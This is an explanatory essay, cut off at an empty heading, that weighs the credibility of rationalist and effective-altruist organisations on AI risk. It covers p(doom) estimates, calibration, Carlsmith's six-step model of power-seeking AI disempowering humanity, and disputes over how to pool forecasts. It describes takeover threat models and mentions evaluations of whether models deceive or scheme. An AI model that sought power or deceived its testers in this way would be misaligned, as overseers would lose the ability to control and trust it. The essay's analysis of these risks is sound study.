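# Are rationalist and effective-altruist organisations credible sources on AI risk?

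## The organisations, their claims about AI, and what makes a source credible

The rationalist community and effective altruism are overlapping movements whose members founded, staffed or funded many of the organisations that now warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). The rationalist community formed around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, and the online forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason better, and they took up the dangers of AI early. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Donors linked to EA fund a large share of the research on AI safety, the effort to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm.

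Their best-known claim is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, a leading AI company, said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained the idea to general readers. The movements became a political target the same month. Mathur's *P(doom)* (2026) reports that an X account linked to the US Department of War announced that the United States would never be "an effective altruist country".

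### Two movements and where they meet

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest rationalist institution, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, nearly the opposite of its present aim. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that such a system's goals might not match human values, and the institute turned to that problem, now called alignment. It took its current name in 2013.

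LessWrong came out of the same effort. In *Rat Traps*, an affectionate but impatient essay on rationalist blogging, Han traces the community to the comments under Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgement, from which Yudkowsky spun off the forum in 2009. MIRI's timeline lists the essays behind the forum as part of his work to build a field around AI risk, so the site for clear thinking was also, from the start, a way to recruit people to that cause. An older LessWrong welcome page acknowledges that the team running the site is "predominantly motivated" by wanting powerful AI to turn out well. In a 2024 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, the blog that serves as the community's second hub, about 35% called themselves liberal, 30% social democratic and 20% libertarian, although outsiders often take the community for libertarian.

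The third rationalist body, the Center for Applied Rationality, dates from 2012 and teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. Anna Salamon, who leads it, says about 1,900 guests have attended programmes lasting four and a half days or longer.

Effective altruism started in Oxford with a focus on charity. In 2009 the philosopher Toby Ord decided to give a large part of his income to effective charities. That November he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and the philosopher William MacAskill to recruit others to a similar pledge. Sixty-four people joined in the first year, and Giving What We Can's *Our history* now puts membership at 10,797. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, the founders' circle set up a charity called the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011 as an umbrella for the pledge and a new careers service,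 80,000 Hours. The careers service has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that nearly all new work would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most of what people can do.

The money came mainly from California. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, ran a joint project called Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The project became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff compare causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money already goes to it, and how much extra funding would help. That method has led them to malaria vaccines, lead poisoning and farm animals as well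 as AI safety, a field that Coefficient Giving (2025) says it "jumpstarted" from 2015.

Rationalist and effective-altruist organisations overlap in people and funding. In a fundraising post for CFAR, the workshop organisation, Salamon writes that most of its donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, largely because it recruited for MIRI, and that effective altruists supplied a significant part of its workshop revenue. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry.

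Writers disagree about how much to make of this. Rao (2026), a critic with many friends inside these circles, treats philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry in *EA Safety* as a single "EA formation" whose borders are too porous for arguments about membership to be worthwhile. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, describes a looser relationship, in which AI safety has become a field with its own institutions, its student groups are displacing EA groups on campuses, and some people working in it regard effective altruism as a legacy movement. Both descriptions can be true, since a field can have its own institutions and still share social ties and funders with the movement it came from. Whether a particular source is labelled EA matters less for judging it than its specific ties: who founded it, who funds it, and where its staff learned to think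 about AI.

### Who does what

Nine organisations come up again and again when journalists and officials cite evidence on AI risk. They do quite different things.

| Organisation | Main work | Ties to the two communities |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Advocacy for halting AI development; earlier, mathematical research | At the core of the rationalist community |
| Center for AI Safety | Advocacy, including a 2023 public statement on extinction risk; technical research | EA grants; its director, Dan Hendrycks, came from academic machine learning |
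| AI Futures Project | Forecasting, notably the scenario *AI 2027* | Close; its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a longtime LessWrong writer |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys | EA grants; methods from the psychologist Philip Tetlock |
| Epoch AI | Data on computing power and AI progress; forecasting | Close; led by Jaime Sevilla |
| METR | Model evaluation: how long a task AI agents can finish | Close; founded by Beth Barnes |
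| Apollo Research | Model evaluation: whether models deceive or scheme | EA grants; London-based |
| Redwood Research | Techniques for using AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy | Close; Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt are its leading figures |
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaking | The largest funder linked to EA |

"Close" is a rough judgement. MacAskill quotes Caleb Parikh, an EA grantmaker, who lists Barnes, Sevilla, Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Yudkowsky among the influential people on AI who are "at the very least EA-adjacent". Parikh drew the list from people who had posted or commented on the EA Forum, which is a low bar. The list shows that they move in the same circles, but not that they agree or take instructions from one another.

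Credibility also depends on the kind of claim a source makes. When METR's staff report that a model completed a given set of programming tasks, they are reporting a measurement. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, extends METR's data into the future. It is a forecast, and it depends on assumptions that the measurement did not need. A campaigner who cites the forecast as a reason to stop AI development adds a view about what governments should do. Someone can accept the measurement and reject both the forecast and the policy view.

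### How far apart their claims lie

Estimates of the risk differ despite the organisations' common roots. MIRI holds that human extinction is the "default outcome" if companies build smarter-than-human AI on the present course, and that the only reasonable response is to stop until someone solves alignment. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2024, Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe at about 70%. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI systems seize control within ten years at around 35%.

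Others in the same community give lower figures. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent who saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced even lower estimates, partly because it included people with no connection to AI safety. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38%. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of all answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. These are the participants' views, not the institute's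 official position, a distinction headlines often omit.

The organisations also differ on remedies and on when they expect AGI. MIRI's staff have drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, while Redwood's researchers design safeguards for companies that will build powerful models anyway. Coefficient Giving's leaders write about AI's "enormous promise" as well as its risks. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' staff edited their announcement to refer to AGI "within the next decade" instead of "by 2030". They now think AGI is more likely to arrive in the first half of the 2030s than before then, but they don't consider either period more likely than not.

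### Degrees of belief, p(doom) and calibration

When no frequency data exist, an explicit probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, which philosophers call a degree of belief or subjective probability. A 3% chance of extinction from AI is a probability of this kind, because nobody has a record of many civilisations that built superhuman AI. A 3% chance of rolling some number on a many-sided die, by contrast, means that the share of rolls landing on that number approaches 3% over many rolls.

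A person who believes a claim to degree 0.1 should regard $10 as a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the claim comes true. (For extinction the bet is only a thought experiment, since nobody would be left to collect.) Degrees of belief must also be consistent. The probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100%, and extinction cannot be more likely than "extinction or disempowerment", which includes it. Someone who breaks these rules can end up accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But the rules only exclude contradictions, so one person can give an event a probability of 1% and another can give it 99% without either breaking them.

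P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Public estimates vary widely. Axios lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they define doom differently. Some mean literal extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. PauseAI, a campaign group that collects the estimates, also warns that speakers often give no time limit.

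A journalist could accurately report Shlegeris's p(doom) as 35% or about 9%, depending on whether "doom" means an AI takeover or human extinction. He puts the probability of a takeover at 35%. He also mostly agrees with his colleague Greenblatt's guess that, if AI did take over, the probability of literal human extinction would be about 25%, counting deaths over the next 300 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction following a takeover.

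Both people who worry about AI risk and sceptics complain that such figures are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives 10% to 20% but adds that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks ironically why people with too many considerations to juggle don't simply make up a number. He was referring to a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Unlike many people who give such figures, Hubinger specified the event and the deadline.

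A probability that begins as a hunch can still be tested if the person makes many forecasts and the events are soon settled. The test is whether the person is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance come true. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each forecast is a number p between 0 and 1, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

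Suppose three people forecast the same five events.

| Event | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | happened | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | happened | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | did not | 60% | 30% | 95% |
| 4 | happened | 60% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 | did not | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.24** | **0.05** | **0.18** |

Ana's calibration is perfect, because three of the five events happened and she said 60% each time. It earns her almost nothing, since she never told a likely event from an unlikely one. Ben did, and scores best. Carla was nearly certain about everything and right four times out of five. Her one mistake cost (0.95 − 0)², or about 0.90, which makes up almost her whole penalty. (Five events are far too few to judge a real forecaster, of course; a lucky guesser could beat Ben.)

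This scoring method works poorly for P(doom). If humanity survives to the deadline, a forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 and a forecast of 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001, so both look excellent. Survival is only 1.1 times as probable on the 1% view as on the 10% view (0.99 divided by 0.90), so it would barely help anyone choose between them. If humanity does not survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Evidence about who forecasts AI well therefore has to come from smaller, shorter-term questions, such as how fast models improve, and it applies to extinction forecasts only to the extent that both require the same skill.

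### Four tests of a source

Calibration is one ground for trusting someone, and four tests cover the main grounds. The test of competence is whether the people behind a claim know its subject. AI risk involves several subjects. An engineer who can measure a model's programming ability may know little about arms-control treaties, and a superforecaster may know little about how companies train models.

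The second test is independence, which depends on whether the source gains money, standing or recruits if people believe the claim, and on where the source's own belief came from. Five organisations that reach the same conclusion separately provide five pieces of evidence, but if their staff all learned the argument from the same essays, they provide something closer to one. A source with an interest in a claim can still be right, and people who know each other can still check it separately, so these ties are only a reason to examine the claim more closely.

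Track record covers what the source predicted and what then happened. A fair count needs predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, and it has to include those that people have forgotten, because anyone looks prescient when only their correct predictions are counted.

The last test is whether an outsider with the right skills can get the data, follow the steps and find any mistakes. An evaluator that publishes its test tasks and the models' answers passes more easily than one that publishes only a summary. A p(doom) given on its own hardly passes, since there may be no steps to follow.

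A source can do well on one of the four tests and badly on another, and the results don't combine into a single grade. For example, a forecaster with a good record may refuse to explain their method, while a campaigner with an obvious stake may publish all their data.

### Testimony and argument

These tests matter most when the audience has to take somebody's word for a claim. If an evaluator reports that a model tried to deceive its testers, and the transcripts are secret, the public has to judge the report partly by the honesty and skill of the people who ran the test. The same applies to a p(doom) estimate given without reasons.

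An argument can be assessed separately from its source. MIRI's argument rests on stated premises: that companies are trying to build smarter-than-human AI, that nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals, and that a system with the wrong goals would cause human extinction. Any of these may be false, but who funds MIRI and how odd its founder seems have no bearing on whether they are. A critic who responds by describing the rationalists' social life has not answered the argument, and a famous person's signature does not fix a weak step in it.

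The mathematician Timothy Gowers shows how the two work together. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he writes that until recently he had worried more about climate change than about AI, though he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI risk. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who announced on receiving a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, invited him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers accepted, disclaiming any expertise, and decided to think the question through for himself. Other people's testimony gave him a reason to examine the question but did not determine his conclusion. His readers can now assess his reasoning without first deciding whether Tsimerman was right to be frightened.

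Few cases divide so cleanly, because arguments about AI rely on factual premises, such as how a model behaved in a test, that most readers must take on trust. Readers also tire of checking long arguments, and someone who checks three steps of twenty is trusting the author for the other seventeen. Even a source whose arguments are all sound can mislead if it publishes only those that support one side. Readers have to consult people who disagree with MIRI to find what its case omits, because reading the case itself more closely won't reveal the omissions.

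## How a judgement about AI risk is turned into a number

Forecasters estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by guessing it directly, by splitting the catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities, or by combining many people's guesses. Published figures often mix these methods. Splitting the catastrophe into steps still requires a guess at each step, and combining guesses doesn't remove mistakes that the contributors share.

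### Guessing outright

Someone who guesses outright weighs everything they know at once and picks the odds that feel fair. Those odds can change from day to day. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the best-known attempt at a careful estimate, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. Two years later he said that on some days he couldn't see how AI could go well, while on others the argument for doom seemed suspiciously specific.

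A guesser can at least check the number for consistency by splitting the future into cases. Carlsmith's example, from 2023, concerned GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They think doom is 50% likely if it is and 10% likely if it isn't. Their overall probability of doom has to be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, or 42%.

If their first instinct was to say 10%, they have contradicted themselves and must change something. Carlsmith suspects that many people make this mistake because AI that is still far off doesn't frighten them. They answer calmly now, then panic when a model they expected arrives.

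### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report concerns one route to disaster, in which AI systems take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain by holding power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

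| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
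| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for most of these numbers. On step 3, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But he thinks developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets, and that they will test for problems and worry about lawsuits. On step 5, he notes that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control, so the world might still act in time to prevent that. Step 1 has the least support, because it comes from his own view of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report. He invites readers to substitute their own figure.

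Small changes to the inputs make a large difference to the result. Suppose a slightly more worried reader multiplies each of the first five probabilities by 1.2, so that 65% becomes 78% and 40% becomes 48%. The product grows by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, to 13%. A slightly calmer reader who divides each of the five by 1.2 gets 2%. Random errors would partly cancel, but someone with a gloomy temperament is likely to err in the same direction at every step. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%, and he reported that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

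Carlsmith soon decided that 5% was too low, and in May 2022 he added a note putting his estimate above 10%. His later explanation relies on a consistency check like the one above. If there is a 65% chance that someone can build APS systems by 2070 and a 5% chance of catastrophe, then the chance of catastrophe once such systems are possible is 5 divided by 65, or about 8%. He imagined facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, and realised that he would be "more than 8% scared". Overruling the calculation with a gut reaction may have been sensible, but it means that the new estimate comes without revised steps for a critic to examine.

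Carlsmith also calls the revision slightly embarrassing. A person with consistent beliefs should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, because if they did, they should already have raised it. Carlsmith more than doubled his soon after publishing. He wondered whether he had seen enough new evidence to justify that, and concluded that it was better to "just say oops".

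Carlsmith's employer was funding AI safety work when he wrote the report, and in it he warned that the people he talks to most about the subject are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it. He left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI, Claude.

### The multiple-stage objection

Sceptics may find 5% alarmist. Yudkowsky and several people around MIRI argue that it is too low, because splitting a claim into many steps produces artificially low numbers. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy.

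The multiplication itself is correct. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The mistakes come from the numbers people multiply. Most people hesitate to say 98% about anything, and might say 80% when they feel fairly sure. Six steps at 98% give 89%, while six at 80% give only 26%, so an author can make a claim look unlikely by adding steps. The same caution makes doom look likely when the steps are things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Someone who gives each of six such conditions 80% ends up with a 26% chance of survival and a 74% chance of doom.

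People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened when they estimate a later one. Step 5 in Carlsmith's chain takes place in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, although companies and governments had strong reasons to prevent it. Their failure is evidence that they might fail again. A reader who pictures today's world instead will give too low a number.

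Finally, catastrophe might not need every step. A company could release a dangerous system by accident, or researchers could build one out of curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to. Carlsmith therefore describes the product of the probabilities as a lower bound, even for the kind of disaster he is studying, and would add perhaps a percentage point or two.

Some of Carlsmith's critics would reverse the structure of his model. The EA Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts his model, in which six conditions must all hold for catastrophe to occur, with one by MIRI's Nate Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes a related criticism in his 2022 review of Carlsmith's report. He thinks that asking how humanity might avoid a catastrophe biases people towards low estimates, and would instead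 ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith tested whether the number of steps in his argument affected his estimate. He cut the argument from six steps to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworded the steps in terms of things going well, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He admits that this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

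A better test comes from Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), for which 42 people interested in AI risk answered questions adapted from Carlsmith's steps and also guessed the final probability directly. Their direct guesses averaged 23.2%, and their average answers to the steps multiplied out to 18.7%. The gap is in the direction that Yudkowsky would predict, but it is modest. (The respondents answered both kinds of question in the same survey, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.)

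### Pooling many guesses

Suppose three people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is about 20%, and the median, or middle answer, is 10%.

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds to the arithmetic mean of probabilities. They convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 1%, 10% and 50% become 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The cube root of the product of these odds is about 0.104, which converts back to a probability of 0.104/1.104, or about 9%. The arithmetic mean of the same three probabilities is about 20%, so the result depends on which average is used.

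The two averages respond very differently to extreme answers. If the least worried of the three changes their answer from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 20%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 9% to about 2%. A single answer of exactly zero would make it zero, whatever the others answered. To avoid this problem in the survey, Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%.

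The right average depends on what the guesses represent. If 1%, 10% and 50% of the balls in three urns are black, and someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball, the chance that it is black is the arithmetic mean, about 20%. Anyone who bet as if the chance were 9%, the figure given by the geometric mean of odds, would lose money in the long run. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay against the geometric method, describes a similar situation in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean there is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3%.

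The geometric method makes more sense when each person has seen different evidence and everyone's guess is partly right. It treats odds of 99 to 1 in favour and 99 to 1 against symmetrically. If a discovery should double everyone's odds, the group's odds also double, whether they pool their views before or after hearing the news. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. Some evidence from past forecasts also suggests that the geometric method does better, although those forecasts were about questions that were soon settled.

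### Bates's 1.6%

Bates's essay combines a chain of steps with a pool of guesses, and its headline figure is far lower than almost any of the numbers above. Bates, who comes from health economics, wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is built, and offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. It gave a figure below 3% as an example of an estimate that would change its plans, so Bates had a reason to look for a surprising answer.

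Bates searched the EA Forum and LessWrong for models that assign a probability to each step towards catastrophe. The search found Carlsmith's report and ten reviews that reused its structure. Bates then surveyed the 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, and treated their disagreement as a measure of how uncertain each step is. For each question in turn, a computer picked one person's answer at random, then multiplied the chosen answers together. It did this 5,000 times. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to ask why humanity has found no sign of alien civilisations.

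About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or more. Bates summarised them with the geometric mean of odds and got 1.6%.

A smaller example shows where the low results come from. Take a chain with only two steps, and suppose that half the experts say 10% for each step and half say 90%. There are four equally likely combinations:

- 10% × 10% = 1%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
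- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 90% × 90% = 81%

Three of the four results are below 10%, because one low answer makes the product low whatever the other answers are. Bates is right about this, and right that people easily overlook it. But the arithmetic mean of the four results is 25%, the same figure as averaging each step to 50% and then multiplying. The two methods always give the same figure when the answers are drawn independently, so uncertainty about the inputs skews the results without lowering their arithmetic mean.

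Critics therefore objected to the last stage of Bates's calculation. Bates treats the 5,000 results as possible worlds, so, as with the urns, the probability to bet on is their arithmetic mean. That was about 9.7%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. (The 18.7% mentioned earlier is higher still because Bates had averaged the answers to each step by their odds, which tends to give a higher figure than the arithmetic mean when most answers are above 50%.) Even without the full data, it is clear that 1.6% is too low a probability to bet on. If 5% of the possible worlds carry a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

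Bates replied that the choice of average was a side issue, since the essay's main point was that people should look at the whole spread of results. The essay compares relying on an average to ordering trousers for 1.97 legs, the average number per person. If humanity is in either a fairly safe world or a very dangerous one, finding out which could be more useful than refining a figure in between. That is a reasonable argument for more research, but it doesn't support the essay's claim that experts overestimate the risk by almost a factor of ten.

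Bates also acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers to different steps are linked. In the two-step example, if the experts who say 10% for one step are right about both steps or wrong about both, the only possible results are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. Bates adds that the survey measures what rationalists interested in AI believe, and is only as accurate as they are.

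### What exactly the question asks

Shlegeris's 35% and 9% differ because they refer to different events. A p(doom) also depends on the deadline and on what the question assumes. In 2023, Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, $231,000 to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. The 21 reviewers gave a 1% chance to Carlsmith's complete chain of events by 2070. They gave a 6% chance to a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Both answers could reflect the same view of AI, because the second question allowed 130 more years, assumed that AGI would be built, and didn't require events to follow Carlsmith's six steps.

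Even the name used for the technology can affect the estimate. The same reviewers gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, but a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then.

People who agree about the danger can still give very different numbers if they use different deadlines. A constant risk of 1% a year would come to about 10% over ten years and about 52% between now and 2100. Real risks are unlikely to be constant, and many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of superhuman systems. A reader therefore can't convert someone's ten-year figure into a figure for the century without knowing how that person thinks the risk is spread over time.

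The definition of catastrophe matters just as much. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an essay on other dangers from AGI, uses older forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, that can yield three different figures. Metaculus users gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. Multiplying the two gives a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. Users also gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, so the chance of near-extinction is 12%. If AGI has a 65% chance of arriving by 2070, and only AGI could cause such a catastrophe, then for someone who assumes AGI will arrive, the 17% is divided by 0.65 and rises to about 27%.

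Some definitions cover much more than deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one category of bad outcome included declines in population and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. Someone could give such a category a high probability out of pessimism about either the future of work or human survival.

Vague wording can also go unnoticed until somebody asks people how they understood the question. Bates found that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant. Some had also assumed that no other disaster would happen before AI could cause one, while others had allowed for that possibility.

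### Finding the disagreement

Carlsmith didn't want readers to put much weight on his 5%. He published numbers because he thought they would help people disagree more productively than phrases like "significant risk" would. His method works well for this purpose. For example, his *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists the reviewers' probabilities for each step alongside their main objections. The superforecasters' median answers differ from his.

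| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

(The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, lower than the 1% they gave for the whole chain. Medians taken one question at a time don't have to multiply to the median of the final answers.)

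The superforecasters' total was 1% and Carlsmith's was 5%, even though the superforecasters thought it more likely that AI would become powerful and that it would be hard to control. Multiplying the probabilities for the first three steps gives 42% for them and 21% for Carlsmith. Their total was lower because they expected people to prevent or contain the worst failures, and they were much less sure that losing control to AI would ruin humanity's future. Whether people can contain failures is partly a factual question, and the way companies and governments respond to early accidents will provide evidence about it. Forecasting records cannot settle how good or bad a future that humans no longer control would be, because that is largely a moral question.

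In Bates's survey, too, the self-described experts differed most from the whole group over whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity. The experts put this at 76%, and all the respondents together put it at 57%. Their direct estimates were 39.1% and 23.2%. Putting the experts' answer to that one question into the whole group's chain raises the product from 18.7% to about 25%, a little over half of the way to the experts' 29.6%, so Bates overstates the effect in thinking that it accounts for almost all of the gap.

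Writing out the steps can also reveal a disagreement between people who arrive at the same total. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will build AGI this century and a 50% chance that it would be fatal if built. Another is certain that AGI will be built this century and thinks it has a 5% chance of being fatal. Both have a p(doom) of 5%. If a company built AGI tomorrow, the first person's estimate would rise to 50% and the second person's would stay at 5%.

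## Whether such numbers should guide policy

If a government restricts AI development because of a 5% chance of catastrophe, the people it restricts will want to know where the 5% came from. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that nobody can give them a good answer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't object to academics forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts privately. But they think a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They too have a position to defend, since their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as something people can keep under control.

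### No similar cases and no theory

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Forecasters always have some freedom in choosing the class, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to forecast this way. In 2015, someone forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro could have compared its situation with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

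A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests give a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the resulting machine.

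Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such guesses "feelings dressed up as numbers". After months of trying to persuade one another in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. Their written reasons were mostly speculation, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

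The danger, on this account, is that people take "10%" more seriously than "I'm quite worried", even when both express the same hunch, because they are used to percentages that come from some method. Officials then judge for themselves how worrying the number is. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

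### Whether a good record would help

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still earn trust by being right about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that exaggerating small risks barely affects ordinary forecasting scores. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always knows the true probability of an event, and another, G, who also knows it but never says less than 1%. G will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, G is wrong on only 1% of questions, and by at most 0.01. That adds about 0.00003 to G's Brier score on those questions and 0.0000003 overall. Luck affects the scores far more, so by their calculation it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that F is better.

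That figure is so large partly because the rare events are mixed in with ordinary ones. Anyone who looked only at rare events could detect G's exaggeration much sooner. If G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, G already looks too pessimistic, because a calibrated forecaster would see that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. Their stronger point is that superintelligence has no reference class, so a forecaster could be well calibrated on earthquakes and bank failures and still know nothing useful about it.

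They also suspect that estimates run too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. They deliberately omit reasons why estimates might run too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict other people. That is a defensible rule for making laws, but it makes their list of biases a poor guide to the size of the risk.

### How easily the estimates move

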